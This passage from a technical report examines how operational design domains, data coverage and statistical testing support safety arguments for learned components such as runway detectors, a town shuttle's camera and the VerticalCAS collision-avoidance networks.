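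Cappi and colleagues had plotted the training positions and reported that they span the whole cone. This is compatible with the later count, because positions can span the cone and also fall outside it. For this reason, the draft standard calls for traceability in both directions, with developers showing that the data cover the domain and also removing data that do not belong. The 64 per cent figure shows that a data set can be built around a domain and widely used before anyone checks and finds that a third of it lies outside. It doesn't show that engineers cannot translate a landing cone into images.

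The boundary is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft positions in five sources, including Google Earth, Bing Maps and the flight simulator X-Plane. The sources place the same runway a few metres apart, so an aircraft near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one source and outside it in another. The researchers added a tolerance band around the cone, called the "Extended ODD", and labelled runways in that band separately.

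### Conditions that nobody listed

So far, this report has discussed written descriptions of conditions. For a camera-based landing system, Cappi and colleagues list temperature, wind, visibility, sensor noise, the slope and roughness of the runway, and fixed obstacles, but note that such a list "could be infinite" depending on the level of detail. In practice, engineers restrict the operating environment to some of the situations a human could handle.

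An endless list would be harmless if most of its entries made no difference to the network, but it is hard to know which ones do. Cappi and colleagues ask experts to sort what is visible in a landing image by importance. The runway's four-sided shape, clear edges and main markings are essential. The control tower and taxiways are helpful but optional, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. Black tyre marks are also optional, although people may unconsciously use them as a clue.

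A network might learn to rely on tyre marks, or on a texture in the tarmac that people can hardly see. It would then fail on a freshly resurfaced runway with new paint, even though the runway satisfies all four parts of the ODD. Few experts would think to require "at least a hundred landings since resurfacing", because a new surface with bright markings is, if anything, easier for a pilot to see.

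So the list that the first premise needs depends on the trained network as well as on the world. Two networks trained on the same images may need different lists. Yet engineers specify the domain before training, because it determines which images they collect. Cappi and colleagues propose using explanation methods after training to find which features a network relied on, and then correcting the list or the training data. This could well expose a dependence on tyre marks, provided somebody examines enough images and recognises what the network is responding to.

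Objects that resemble runways pose a similar problem. From several kilometres away, a runway's markings are too small to see, and a stretch of motorway has the same shape and clear edges. Cappi and colleagues suggest using the model's false detections to compile a further list of features that rule out a runway, such as cars and a central barrier, but nobody can complete that list in advance either.

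Engineers can reasonably hope to specify the conditions of a landing approach and leave only runway recognition to learning. Standards fix the runway markings, and six ranges describe the approach cone, but nobody can write down the rule that determines which pixels make up a runway. Dario and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about landing when they remark that engineers mostly use learned models because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

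To support a safety argument, however, the description has to include every condition that makes recognition unreliable, and someone who could list them all would already know a great deal about how to recognise a runway by explicit rules. The more a task needs a learned component, the less anyone should trust a claim that its list of conditions is complete. For the take-off model, which has two numerical inputs, a physicist could probably name temperature and the few other variables that matter. For the camera, expert review under EASA's guidance can find omissions but cannot show that none remain.

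### Splitting the domain and revising it

Dividing a domain into small pieces, each with its own limits and tests, can make it more manageable. Kaakai and colleagues mention such a proposal for automated vehicles by Koopman, Osyk and Weast, who call the pieces "µODDs", or micro-ODDs.

The revised landing cone divides the approach into three segments, so the permitted roll can vary with distance from the runway. An aircraft may still be banking by 25° at 5,000 metres as it lines up with the runway, but at 500 metres the same bank is outside the domain. With a single range for roll, Bougacha and colleagues would have had to allow 30° all the way to the runway or forbid it everywhere.

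The number of pieces grows quickly. Ten attributes with three bands each give 59,049 combinations. Splitting also doesn't separate inputs by conditions missing from the original list, so the resurfaced runway falls in the same piece as a worn one at the same distance and angle. If a model does much worse in one piece than in its neighbours, engineers may investigate and find the unlisted condition, but only if that condition is concentrated in that piece.

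Another approach is to assume that the first description will be wrong and correct it with experience. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover misclassified data during testing, while validating the domain, or by analysing records from service. They then add a parameter or change a range. EASA asks applicants to plan for this by specifying what data the constituent must record in operation.

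Outliers are easier to discover in operation than novelties. When cargo aircraft keep exceeding Mach 0.4, the rejected inputs accumulate in the records and someone investigates. Novel inputs leave no record of rejection because the system accepts them. To discover that temperature matters, someone has to notice that the model's answers were wrong on hot days, and the records must include the temperature. In the worst case, people discover this only when investigating an accident.

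Rare conditions also take a long time to appear. Suppose an unlisted condition occurs once in 100,000 landings, independently each time. After 100,000 landings, the chance that no aircraft has met it is still 37 per cent. Revision improves a domain over the life of a fleet, but an assessor cannot conclude from it that today's description is complete, which is the first premise. A revised domain is also a new precondition, so engineers have to check whether the old data and tests still support it. A landing with 15° of yaw was outside the 2024 cone and is inside the 2026 one, so the training data for a network trained only on the earlier domain would include no such landing.

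### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen and colleagues reverse the usual order by calculating a domain from records of the conditions that a system has encountered.

Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as altitude or speed. After removing duplicates, the method treats every remaining point xᵢ as an anchor and gives any other condition x a local affinity to it, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance:

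αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets how far the anchor's influence reaches along each parameter. With a single parameter, the affinity is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the anchor in units of that reach. The affinity is 0.61 at d = 1 and 0.01 at d = 3.

The method then combines the affinities to all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

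A condition is inside the domain if α(x) ≥ ζ, where ζ is a threshold. A condition halfway between two records, at d = 1 from each, has a combined affinity of 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. It would be inside the domain with a threshold of 0.8, although neither record would be enough by itself.

The shape of the result depends on the reach of each anchor and the threshold ζ. An anchor's reach depends on the distance to its nearest neighbour, so anchors in crowded regions reach far enough to bridge the gaps between them, while isolated ones have little influence. To choose ζ, the method sets some records aside and picks a threshold that excludes no more than a chosen share of conditions like them, for example 10 per cent. If engineers also supply conditions they know to be unacceptable, the method reduces the influence of nearby anchors until the affinity at each of those points falls below a fixed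 maximum.

An alternative is to draw the tightest convex boundary around all the records, but this also encloses any hole in the middle. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system from which they had excluded one region. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from that region, while the kernel method accepted 4 per cent. When they added known points from the region as unacceptable conditions, that figure fell to about 0.6 per cent. The kernel method is an advance on the problem of dependent parameters because the domain is built from the combinations that occurred, so nobody has to write the dependence down.

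They also tested how well the method recovers a domain that experts had already defined. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical part of the collision-avoidance system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the experts' domain, but it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal part. These results are consistent with the 10 per cent limit on wrongful exclusions, because that limit applies only to conditions distributed like the records, and the records contain no conditions from large parts of the experts' domain.

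A domain built this way errs mostly on the side of caution in the recorded parameters, but it offers no protection against variation in the others. If the take-off records contain only Mach number and altitude, then Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet has a high affinity even on an exceptionally hot day, because it lies close to the anchors. People still choose the parameters, and the calculation does not correct for any they leave out.

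The method also does not support the second premise, because its inputs are measured conditions and its synthetic tests used at most twelve parameters, far fewer than the numbers in even a small image. Sparse data caused difficulty even with five parameters. In a test with that many parameters and a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain was at most 3 per cent with the standard rule for the anchors' reach, but up to 59 per cent with a shorter reach. Choosing the threshold from held-out records kept wrongful exclusions near their target, but the five-parameter test shows that much of the boundary can depend on the anchors' reach, a setting unrelated to flying.

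### Whether collected data can state an intention

An ODD in J3016's sense specifies the conditions in which a system is intended to operate, whereas a set of records contains only conditions in which something has operated. Christensen and colleagues accept that a domain derived from records therefore includes any dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes suitable ones that were not. They intend the method to support domains that experts write, and they leave it to a separate assessment to determine whether operation inside the domain is safe.

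The argument's five premises include a further problem in the third, which is that the data cover the domain. If engineers define the domain as the region where they have data, this premise becomes true almost by definition, and checking it no longer tests anything. The argument then leaves out the question of what the aircraft must be able to do, which nobody has answered.

Engineers already let their data shape domains to some extent. Kaakai and colleagues started the model's domain at sea level because records were missing, and Cappi and colleagues kept to daylight because of an image generator. In both cases, people chose the restriction and reported it to the level above, where someone else had to provide for the excluded conditions. Engineers can likewise use a calculated boundary to state what they intend if they examine it, adopt it and take responsibility for whatever falls outside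 it, but otherwise it only summarizes the records.

The method is therefore most useful when engineers compare its result with a domain that somebody has already written. Records of take-offs at Mach 0.45 would show that the written limits had overlooked the cargo aircraft. If the written domain extended below sea level but the records did not, engineers would have to collect data there or prevent the model from being used there.

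## Measuring whether data cover the domain

The third premise is that the data cover the set of permitted inputs. Data coverage is the degree to which a data set contains examples from every part of the domain. Engineers have to find the parts of the written domain that their data don't cover before they can collect the missing data. EASA calls coverage "completeness" and also asks for representativeness, the degree to which conditions appear in the data as often as they will in operation.

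A data set can be representative without covering the domain, or the reverse. Suppose that one in 10,000 images from the town shuttle's camera shows a cyclist approaching out of a low sun. A random sample of 1,000 images from a year of service is representative, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it contains no such cyclist. Engineers could instead stage the scene with a volunteer and build a set in which every condition in the domain appears equally often. That set covers the domain, but it shows such cyclists far more often than the shuttle will meet them.

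The difference matters when someone calculates an error rate from test results, because the rate depends on the mix of conditions, as it did for the No Entry signs in fog. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7 per cent, but a tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent. The tester could correct this by weighting the results for each animal by its share of the population.

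Weighting can't make up for missing coverage, because a tester who photographed no dogs has no dog results to weight. Weighting is also unreliable when a class has few examples. If five images represent half of what the camera will see, half of the final figure depends on those five. So coverage is the more basic requirement for the third premise. Representativeness matters mainly for the fourth, where results on the data have to predict results in service.

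### Objectives without numbers

Under objective DM-08 of EASA's 2024 concept paper, an applicant confirms that the domain and the data sets are appropriate. Among other things, EASA expects the applicant to verify that the test data cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under objective LM-16, the applicant confirms that testing of the trained model is complete. This includes evaluating the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and covering the whole domain when checking that the model's output stays stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise.

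EASA does not say what level is necessary for either objective or which measure to use. A pair of parameters such as altitude and speed has infinitely many combinations until someone divides each parameter into ranges, and EASA leaves the ranges to the applicant. It suggests one possible method, which is to divide the parameter space into boxes as small as each parameter requires and count the data points in each box. It expects the assessment to vary from case to case and to need a good deal of expert judgement.

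EASA was counting on a research project, MLEAP, to fill in some of this. In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on more than 80 references and tested the most promising methods, first on small practice data sets and then on aviation tasks. Most of the methods were designed for other purposes and did not directly measure coverage or representativeness. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis, though the team found the methods useful for structuring an assessment. EASA (2024) presented the project that July, noting the lack of purpose-built tools and calling the balance between representativeness and diversity delicate. The two can conflict because, in a data set of fixed size, each extra image of a rare condition replaces an image of a common one.

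### Bins, pairs and triples

The most direct way to measure coverage is to divide each attribute into bins and calculate the fraction of bin combinations that contain data. With n attributes of k bins each, there are kⁿ combinations, so the number soon becomes unmanageable as attributes are added.

Checking each attribute separately is much easier than checking combinations, but it can miss large gaps. Suppose half of the shuttle's images show rain and half show dry weather, while half show a cyclist and half a pedestrian. Each of the four conditions is well represented. But if all the cyclists appear in dry weather, all the pedestrians appear in rain, and two of the four combinations are missing: cyclists in rain and pedestrians in dry weather.

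Covering every pair of values is a compromise that avoids testing every combination. For the shuttle, five attributes with four values each (rainfall, light, nearest road user, street type and speed) give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Speeds here stop at 25 km/h, the shuttle's limit in rain, so that its domain permits every combination. The five attributes form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160. Each scenario covers ten of these, so testers need at least 16 scenarios, and 16 are enough if no pair of values repeats.

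Here are three of the attributes in such a set, with the nearest road user in the cells:

| Rainfall | Overcast | High sun | Low sun behind | Low sun ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Bus |
| Below 0.8 mm/h | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Bus | Car |
| 0.8 to 1.6 mm/h | Car | Bus | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
| 1.6 to 2.5 mm/h | Bus | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |

Each road user appears once in every row and once in every column. The street types and speeds follow two more such squares, chosen so that each value is paired exactly once with every value of every other attribute.

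The 16 scenarios combine the heaviest rain and low sun ahead only with a pedestrian, so none includes a cyclist in those conditions. They contain 160 of the 640 possible triples of values from the five attributes, and 16 of the 1,024 full combinations. Covering every triple takes 64 scenarios, and covering every set of four values takes 256.

Covering pairs of conditions is enough only if no failure needs three conditions at once. An engineer could read the flap routine's code to see which inputs interact, but can't do the same for a camera network. The network may well detect a cyclist in low sun and a cyclist in rain, but miss one when low sun glares off a wet road. The pairs in LM-16 therefore look like a minimum for image networks.

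Wiesbrock raises a different objection, that combinatorial selection ignores how often each combination occurs. The share of the 16 scenarios that the shuttle passes is therefore not an estimate of its success rate in town. This objection applies only when testers use the scenarios to estimate a rate, and they can still use them to look for failures.

### Hulls, spheres and densities

Some measures avoid bins by treating each record as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. Hirschle and colleagues compared three such measures, and Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) summarise the comparison in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

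One measure is the share of the domain's volume that lies inside the convex hull of the records. Christensen and colleagues used the same kind of boundary to enclose the excluded region in their test. New records inside the hull don't change the figure. With five attributes, 32 records at the corners of the domain would give 100 per cent coverage even with no records in the middle. Hulls are also hard to compute when there are many attributes.

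Another measure is the total volume of spheres drawn around the records, each containing the conditions that its record is supposed to represent. The result depends heavily on the radius. In dry weather, the shuttle may drive at 0 to 40 km/h. Suppose its dry-weather records are at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 km/h. If each represents speeds within 1 km/h on either side, the five intervals add up to 10 km/h, or 25 per cent of the range. If each represents speeds within 5 km/h on either side, they add up to 50 km/h, or 125 per cent, because the first and last intervals extend beyond the range.

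Hirschle and colleagues favour density estimation, which scales better and shows where data are thin. It places a smooth hump K on each of the N records and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) · [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − x_N)].

A low density p(x) marks a region with little data. The width of the hump plays the same role as the radius, since wide humps hide real gaps and narrow ones create false gaps between close neighbours. Density also conflates coverage with frequency, because it may be low either when engineers neglected a condition or when the condition is rare and the data accurately reflect that.

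EASA also suggests visually inspecting the data with principal component analysis, which compresses many attributes into two or three axes. An empty patch in the plot may indicate missing data, but a plot with no empty patches is weak evidence of coverage because the compression can hide gaps. For example, the points of a hollow ball fill a disc when flattened onto a sheet of paper.

### Counting combinations in a collision-avoidance system

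Stefani and colleagues turn EASA's suggestion to use boxes into a full procedure and apply it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system in which neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They treat the system's five inputs as its domain.

| Input | Range | Bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
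| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The procedure starts by grouping related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, to reduce their number. VerticalCAS has so few inputs that the researchers skip this step.

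The next step is a dependency analysis, which distinguishes relations set by physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data. A statistical relation can show that a combination is unlikely, but a criterion that requires every combination still includes it, and engineers need the certification authority's agreement to leave it out. In VerticalCAS, the relevant relations follow from how aircraft move.

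The researchers turn these relations into two constraints. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. The greatest relative altitude that still matters, in feet, is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ),

where τ is the number of seconds to closest approach, 100 feet is the threshold for a near mid-air collision, and 53.3 feet per second is the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute. With 10 seconds left, only altitudes within about 633 feet count. From 26 seconds upwards, the whole range counts. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for instance because the pilot's own aircraft is below the other one and descending.

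Then the researchers choose the bins. Each altitude bin is 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and the bins for vertical speed and time are 200 feet per minute and one second wide. The coverage ratio is

r = (permitted combinations that contain data) / (all permitted combinations).

A single data point is enough to fill a combination, and coverage is sufficient only when r = 1.

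The five inputs have 55,296,000 combinations. Using a single bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory reduces this to 192,000, and the two constraints remove 60 per cent of those, leaving 76,416.

The researchers used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. These rows fill only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 per cent, although an even spread would put about ten rows in each. The constraints leave 76,416 combinations, of which the rows fill 2,001, or 2.62 per cent. So more than two thirds of the filled combinations were ones that the constraints remove. The simulated aircraft followed the system's advice, and probably spent much of each encounter moving apart.

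A related study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), examined data from the group's simulations one input at a time, with somewhat different ranges and bins. The data filled about 90 per cent of the bins for altitude, 64 per cent for the aircraft's own vertical speed and all the bins for time. An assessor who saw only these figures might think the data covered most of the domain.

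Nobody designed the simulations to cover the domain, so their low coverage is not a fault. The study's most useful product is the list of 74,415 combinations that remain empty, because engineers can turn each one into a new scenario, run it and count again.

### Reasons for removing a combination

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative because it removes only combinations that are provably impossible or not critical. The rule is reasonable, but the case study doesn't follow it consistently.

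By far the largest cut in the number of combinations, 99.7 per cent, comes before the constraints are applied. The researchers use a single bin for the previous advisory because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter, but it is still an input to the system and may change the advice. If the data contained only one previous advisory for each of the 192,000 combinations, every combination would be filled, but the other eight advisories would be untested in each.

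They use a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed because it flew level in all their simulated scenarios. Real aircraft climb and descend, so the available data have again shaped the domain. The 1.97 million rows could fill at most 3.6 per cent of the original 55.3 million combinations, even if no two rows shared a combination.

The altitude limit is much better justified, because an aircraft can't close a gap faster than it can climb or descend. But it also assumes that the other aircraft stays level. If both can move at 3,200 feet per minute, as the researchers acknowledge, the limit widens twice as fast, and the whole altitude range matters from about 13 seconds.

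Excluding aircraft that are moving apart accounts for most of the 60 per cent, and this constraint is harder to defend than the altitude limit. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 500 feet below the other one and descending, with 30 seconds left. The altitude limit keeps this case because the aircraft could stop descending and climb 500 feet in about ten seconds, so a collision is still possible. The other constraint removes it because the gap is growing. But VerticalCAS is meant to change how the aircraft is moving, so a faulty network could create a conflict by telling the pilot to climb. Testing these encounters would reveal that fault.

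Engineers also need to justify their bin widths. If they halve the bin width for all three remaining inputs, the number of combinations rises from 192,000 to 1,536,000, and the coverage figure changes even though the data are the same. The researchers relied on expert judgement and used equal-width bins throughout. They suggest that a fuller study should use finer bins where an advisory matters most, when the pilot still has time to react.

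Ideally, the network would behave the same way throughout a bin, so that one row could represent the rest. But the advice may switch from "climb" to nothing in the middle of a 30-foot bin, much as the flap routine failed between 181 and 182 knots. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the bins until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources. The method is also somewhat circular, because engineers would need to know where the network fails before they could choose the bins that tell them where to test.

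### Comparing the proportions with a target

Representativeness needs a target, a statement of how often each condition occurs in operation. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 collaboration with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, engineers worked with a neural network that predicts the remaining useful life of a component. As Stefani and colleagues recount, they compared how long flights spent in each phase with the bell-shaped distributions that the domain prescribed. Their main tool was the chi-squared test, which is one of the tests that EASA suggests:

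χ² = Σ (Qᵢ − n · pᵢ)² / (n · pᵢ), summed over all bins i,

where n is the number of data points, Qᵢ is the number found in bin i and pᵢ is the share that the target assigns to it. If χ² is too large, the data fail.

The ForMuLA engineers found that the χ² test could reject data that looked like a good match, that the result changed with the chosen significance level, and that small data sets made the test unreliable. Stefani and colleagues found that it rejected large data sets over tiny mismatches. Suppose a condition makes up 50.5 per cent of the data instead of the intended 50 per cent. With 1,000 points, χ² is 0.1, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 1.97 million points and the same proportions, χ² is 197, and the test rejects the data. In their study, the test rejected even the times to closest approach, which matched their target almost perfectly. The test also assumes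 independent samples, but rows from the same simulated flight resemble one another.

They therefore divide χ² by n and take the square root, which gives a measure called Cramér's V. In the 50.5 per cent example it is 0.01 however many points there are. They use it together with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all bins i,

where qᵢ is the share of the data in bin i. D is zero when the data match the target and grows when the data are thin where the target expects many. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers give each empty bin a share of one in a million. This choice affects the result. With natural logarithms, an empty bin that should hold 1 per cent of the data adds about 0.09 to D, but it would add 0.16 if the substitute share were one in a billion.

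For relative altitude, the data filled 90 per cent of the bins. D was 1.04, well above the researchers' failure threshold of 0.5, while Cramér's V was 0.17, which they rate as good. The researchers proposed their own thresholds because EASA sets none for either measure. They also assumed the target distribution, a broad bell curve across the whole range, whereas most of the data had altitude differences of 500 feet or less. They acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the failure partly reflects an unrealistic target, and the data may resemble real encounters more closely than the target does.

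The study also compares each input with its target separately. The shuttle's images of cyclists in dry weather and pedestrians in rain would pass this check, because rain and cyclists each appear in half of the images, as their targets require.

ForMuLA's approach to coverage, which was similar to the VerticalCAS study's, called for dividing the domain into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. But Stefani and colleagues point out that its engineers demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye, and left the size of the subspaces open. The VerticalCAS study replaces the visual check with a number but also leaves the size of the subspaces to judgement.

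Wiesbrock addresses the problem of combinations by adding probabilities to the domain description. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties. A complete probability table for the five shuttle attributes would need 1,023 numbers. In Wiesbrock's model, engineers instead provide 15 numbers for how often each value occurs on its own, and mark which attributes depend on each other and roughly how. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. In a railway example, high-speed lines have gentler curves than regional ones, and the modeller only has to mark this relation as "linear".

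Testers can draw scenarios from such a model in realistic proportions, or use it to weight results they already have. But where statistics are missing, whoever builds the model has to guess the distributions. The railway example uses uniform distributions for the movements of the train and cars, and Wiesbrock notes that it ignores drivers slowing down near a crossing. The approach has not yet been thoroughly tested on an actual AI system.

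Drawing scenarios by frequency also leaves rare conditions with few or no tests, however dangerous they are. The VerticalCAS study has the opposite weakness, because it gives a combination that might never occur the same weight as one that occurs daily. As a partial solution, Wiesbrock proposes setting requirements for subgroups and sampling within each. In one example, a system for detecting people on railway tracks must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equal in size, the average miss rate roughly meets the requirement, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit.

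A single data set must be very large to satisfy both coverage and representativeness. If the rarest required combination occurs once in a million encounters, a data set in the right proportions needs about a million encounters to include it even once. Keeping two sets requires less data, with one that includes every required combination and a representative one for estimating the error rate.

### Conditions sampled and conditions handled

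All of these measures count only the listed attributes. If runway wear is not listed, a bin that covers both worn and resurfaced runways can be filled with worn ones alone. EASA acknowledges this problem for images, noting that nobody could codify every possible background.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues defined for automated driving. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits the engineers' catalogue of scenario types. The second can expose some omissions, because if a stretch of driving fits none of the types, the catalogue is incomplete. This works for events that stand out, such as a horse on the town loop. It wouldn't reveal the resurfaced runway, because a landing there fits an existing type.

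A filled bin also does not show whether the component gave the right answer. Stefani and colleagues make this point with a model from conventional software testing, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an output. Filling a bin corresponds only to running the code. If the shuttle has one image of a cyclist in rain and low sun, and the network misses the cyclist in it, the combination still counts as covered. A network could fail on every image in a test set with 100 per cent coverage.

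## What tests inside the domain prove about untested inputs

Suppose the shuttle's test images cover every bin in its domain, and the network finds the cyclist in all of them. The fourth premise is that these results also hold for untested images. Classical testers make the same assumption when they run the flap routine at 200 knots and accept the result for 201.

### Why one rainy image cannot stand for another

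In the flap routine, a test of one input can stand for the rest of its class because the code handles them all in the same branch. A network's code has no such branch for cyclists in rain. The class "cyclist, light rain, low sun" comes only from the domain description, and nothing guarantees that the network will treat all inputs in that class alike.

In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) use the term "believed equivalence" for a class of inputs that experts expect to give the same result. Experts sort images into categories, such as day or night and whether there is a vehicle ahead. The belief stands as long as all tested images with the same categories give the same result. In one example, experts expect a detector to find the vehicle ahead on any straight road in sunny weather. When the detector misses a white vehicle on a snow-covered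 road, engineers have to change the network or split the class.

This standard is easy to meet. If testers use only one image per combination, no two results within a combination can disagree, so the shuttle's 16 pairwise scenarios would meet it automatically. When the component fails on an image, engineers can always restore agreement by adding a category that separates that image from the others. The split is a useful record of the weakness, but engineers are still assuming that the component handles all inputs in each new class alike, as they did with the old class.

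Even within a class made up of one image and its near-copies, a network can get some inputs right and others wrong. An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong although it differs only slightly from one the network gets right. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between programs that prove or refute statements about networks. One set of 45 problems used three networks that recognise German traffic signs, two of them with over 95 per cent accuracy. The task in each problem was to determine whether the network's answer could change if every number in an image moved by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, on a scale of 0 to 255. The winning program found such a change in 36 cases, and no program ruled one out in any of the other nine. Each limit applied to nine problems, so at least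 nine of the 36 cases involved changes of 3 or less.

To assume that a test result on one image also holds for similar images, testers would need a general rule that a network treats nearly identical images alike. A single adversarial example refutes that rule, even though people usually find such examples by searching for them and a camera might never produce one by chance.

### What a run of successes proves

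Without such a rule, testers can use statistics. If a component fails on a fraction p of its inputs, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and is lower for larger p. After n representative tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

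Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. If testers must show this separately for each of the 1,024 combinations of the shuttle's five attributes, they need about 30.7 million. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 everywhere, about 51 combinations would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about all the combinations at once, testers would need about 102 million tests.

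These figures assume that no test fails. With one failure, the original claim about the whole domain needs about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 is not strict for single images, since a camera that takes ten images a second produces 10,000 in 17 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 images in about 17 minutes. If those images show only 20 cyclists, the network will tend to find or miss each cyclist in many successive frames. The recording may provide little more evidence than 20 independent tests, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. Replaying the recording adds no evidence, because a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image.

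The test images must also come from the same distribution as the images in operation. The most accurate of the traffic-sign networks recognised 96 per cent of German signs, 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 82 per cent of Chinese signs, even though its developers had removed the foreign sign types that had no German counterpart. Its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times its rate on German ones. More tests on German signs would have made the estimate of the German error rate more precise but would not have revealed the higher Chinese rate. The shuttle has a milder version of this problem whenever the season changes or the bus company repaints its fleet.

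The bound applies to one fixed network. Retraining a network to correct one failure can cause errors on images it used to get right, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. Engineers can run the old test images through the new network, but if they used the old failures to guide the retraining, those images are no longer independent evidence. A manufacturer that updates its network every month would need to collect enough fresh evidence each time.

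### Errors inside the domain

A component can fail while every condition in its ODD holds. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Rare European signs are inside the detector's domain, unlike Chinese signs, but the network may not have learned them because only a few training images show them. The network may also fail to learn a sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score happened to work poorly for it. Checks on weather and location can't catch either error, because those conditions are still within the ODD. Catching them requires a monitor designed to detect the model's own mistakes.

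An average failure rate can hide errors concentrated in rare conditions. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the shuttle's images shows a cyclist against low sun on a wet road, and the network misses the cyclist in every one. If it makes no other mistakes, its failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the shuttle would fail to detect any cyclist it met in those conditions.

Testing each combination separately would expose this error if the list includes the combination where it occurs. This would require the 30.7 million tests, and a good average result within a combination can still conceal failures under a rare, unlisted condition.

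### From the risk to an aircraft to a miss rate per image

A limit such as 1 in 10,000 ought to come from the harm that a failure could cause. Aviation guidance for conventional software deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on rigorous development instead. Pai argues that a learned component does need one, and derives it for the network that looks for No Entry signs:

1. A missing or false warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking for the signs. Regulators accept a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for such failures.
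2. An analysis of how failures combine gives the learned component a budget of 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
3. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails only if it misses the sign in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, the chance of at least 7 misses is

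Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

The network is therefore allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten, so testers can't use the 3/n bound here and have to measure the miss rate. Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent images for the measured rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate with 99.9 per cent probability.

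The limit of one miss in ten images holds only if misses are independent across the 12 images, but these show the same sign in the same light a fraction of a second apart. If the network always found the sign in all 12 or in none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. In a milder and more realistic case, glare hides one sign in 1,000 from the network completely, and the network misses the others in 5 per cent of images. Its overall miss rate is then about 5.1 per cent per image, well within the one-in-ten limit, but it misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is five times the permitted rate for signs.

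Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. Pai uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, and testers have to check them with realistic image sequences. This is the right approach, but it means that a good miss rate per image can't replace a test of the whole component. By the 3/n rule, confirming the whole component's requirement would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. Even that test would cover only missed signs, since Pai leaves false alarms for later work and assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a No Entry sign.

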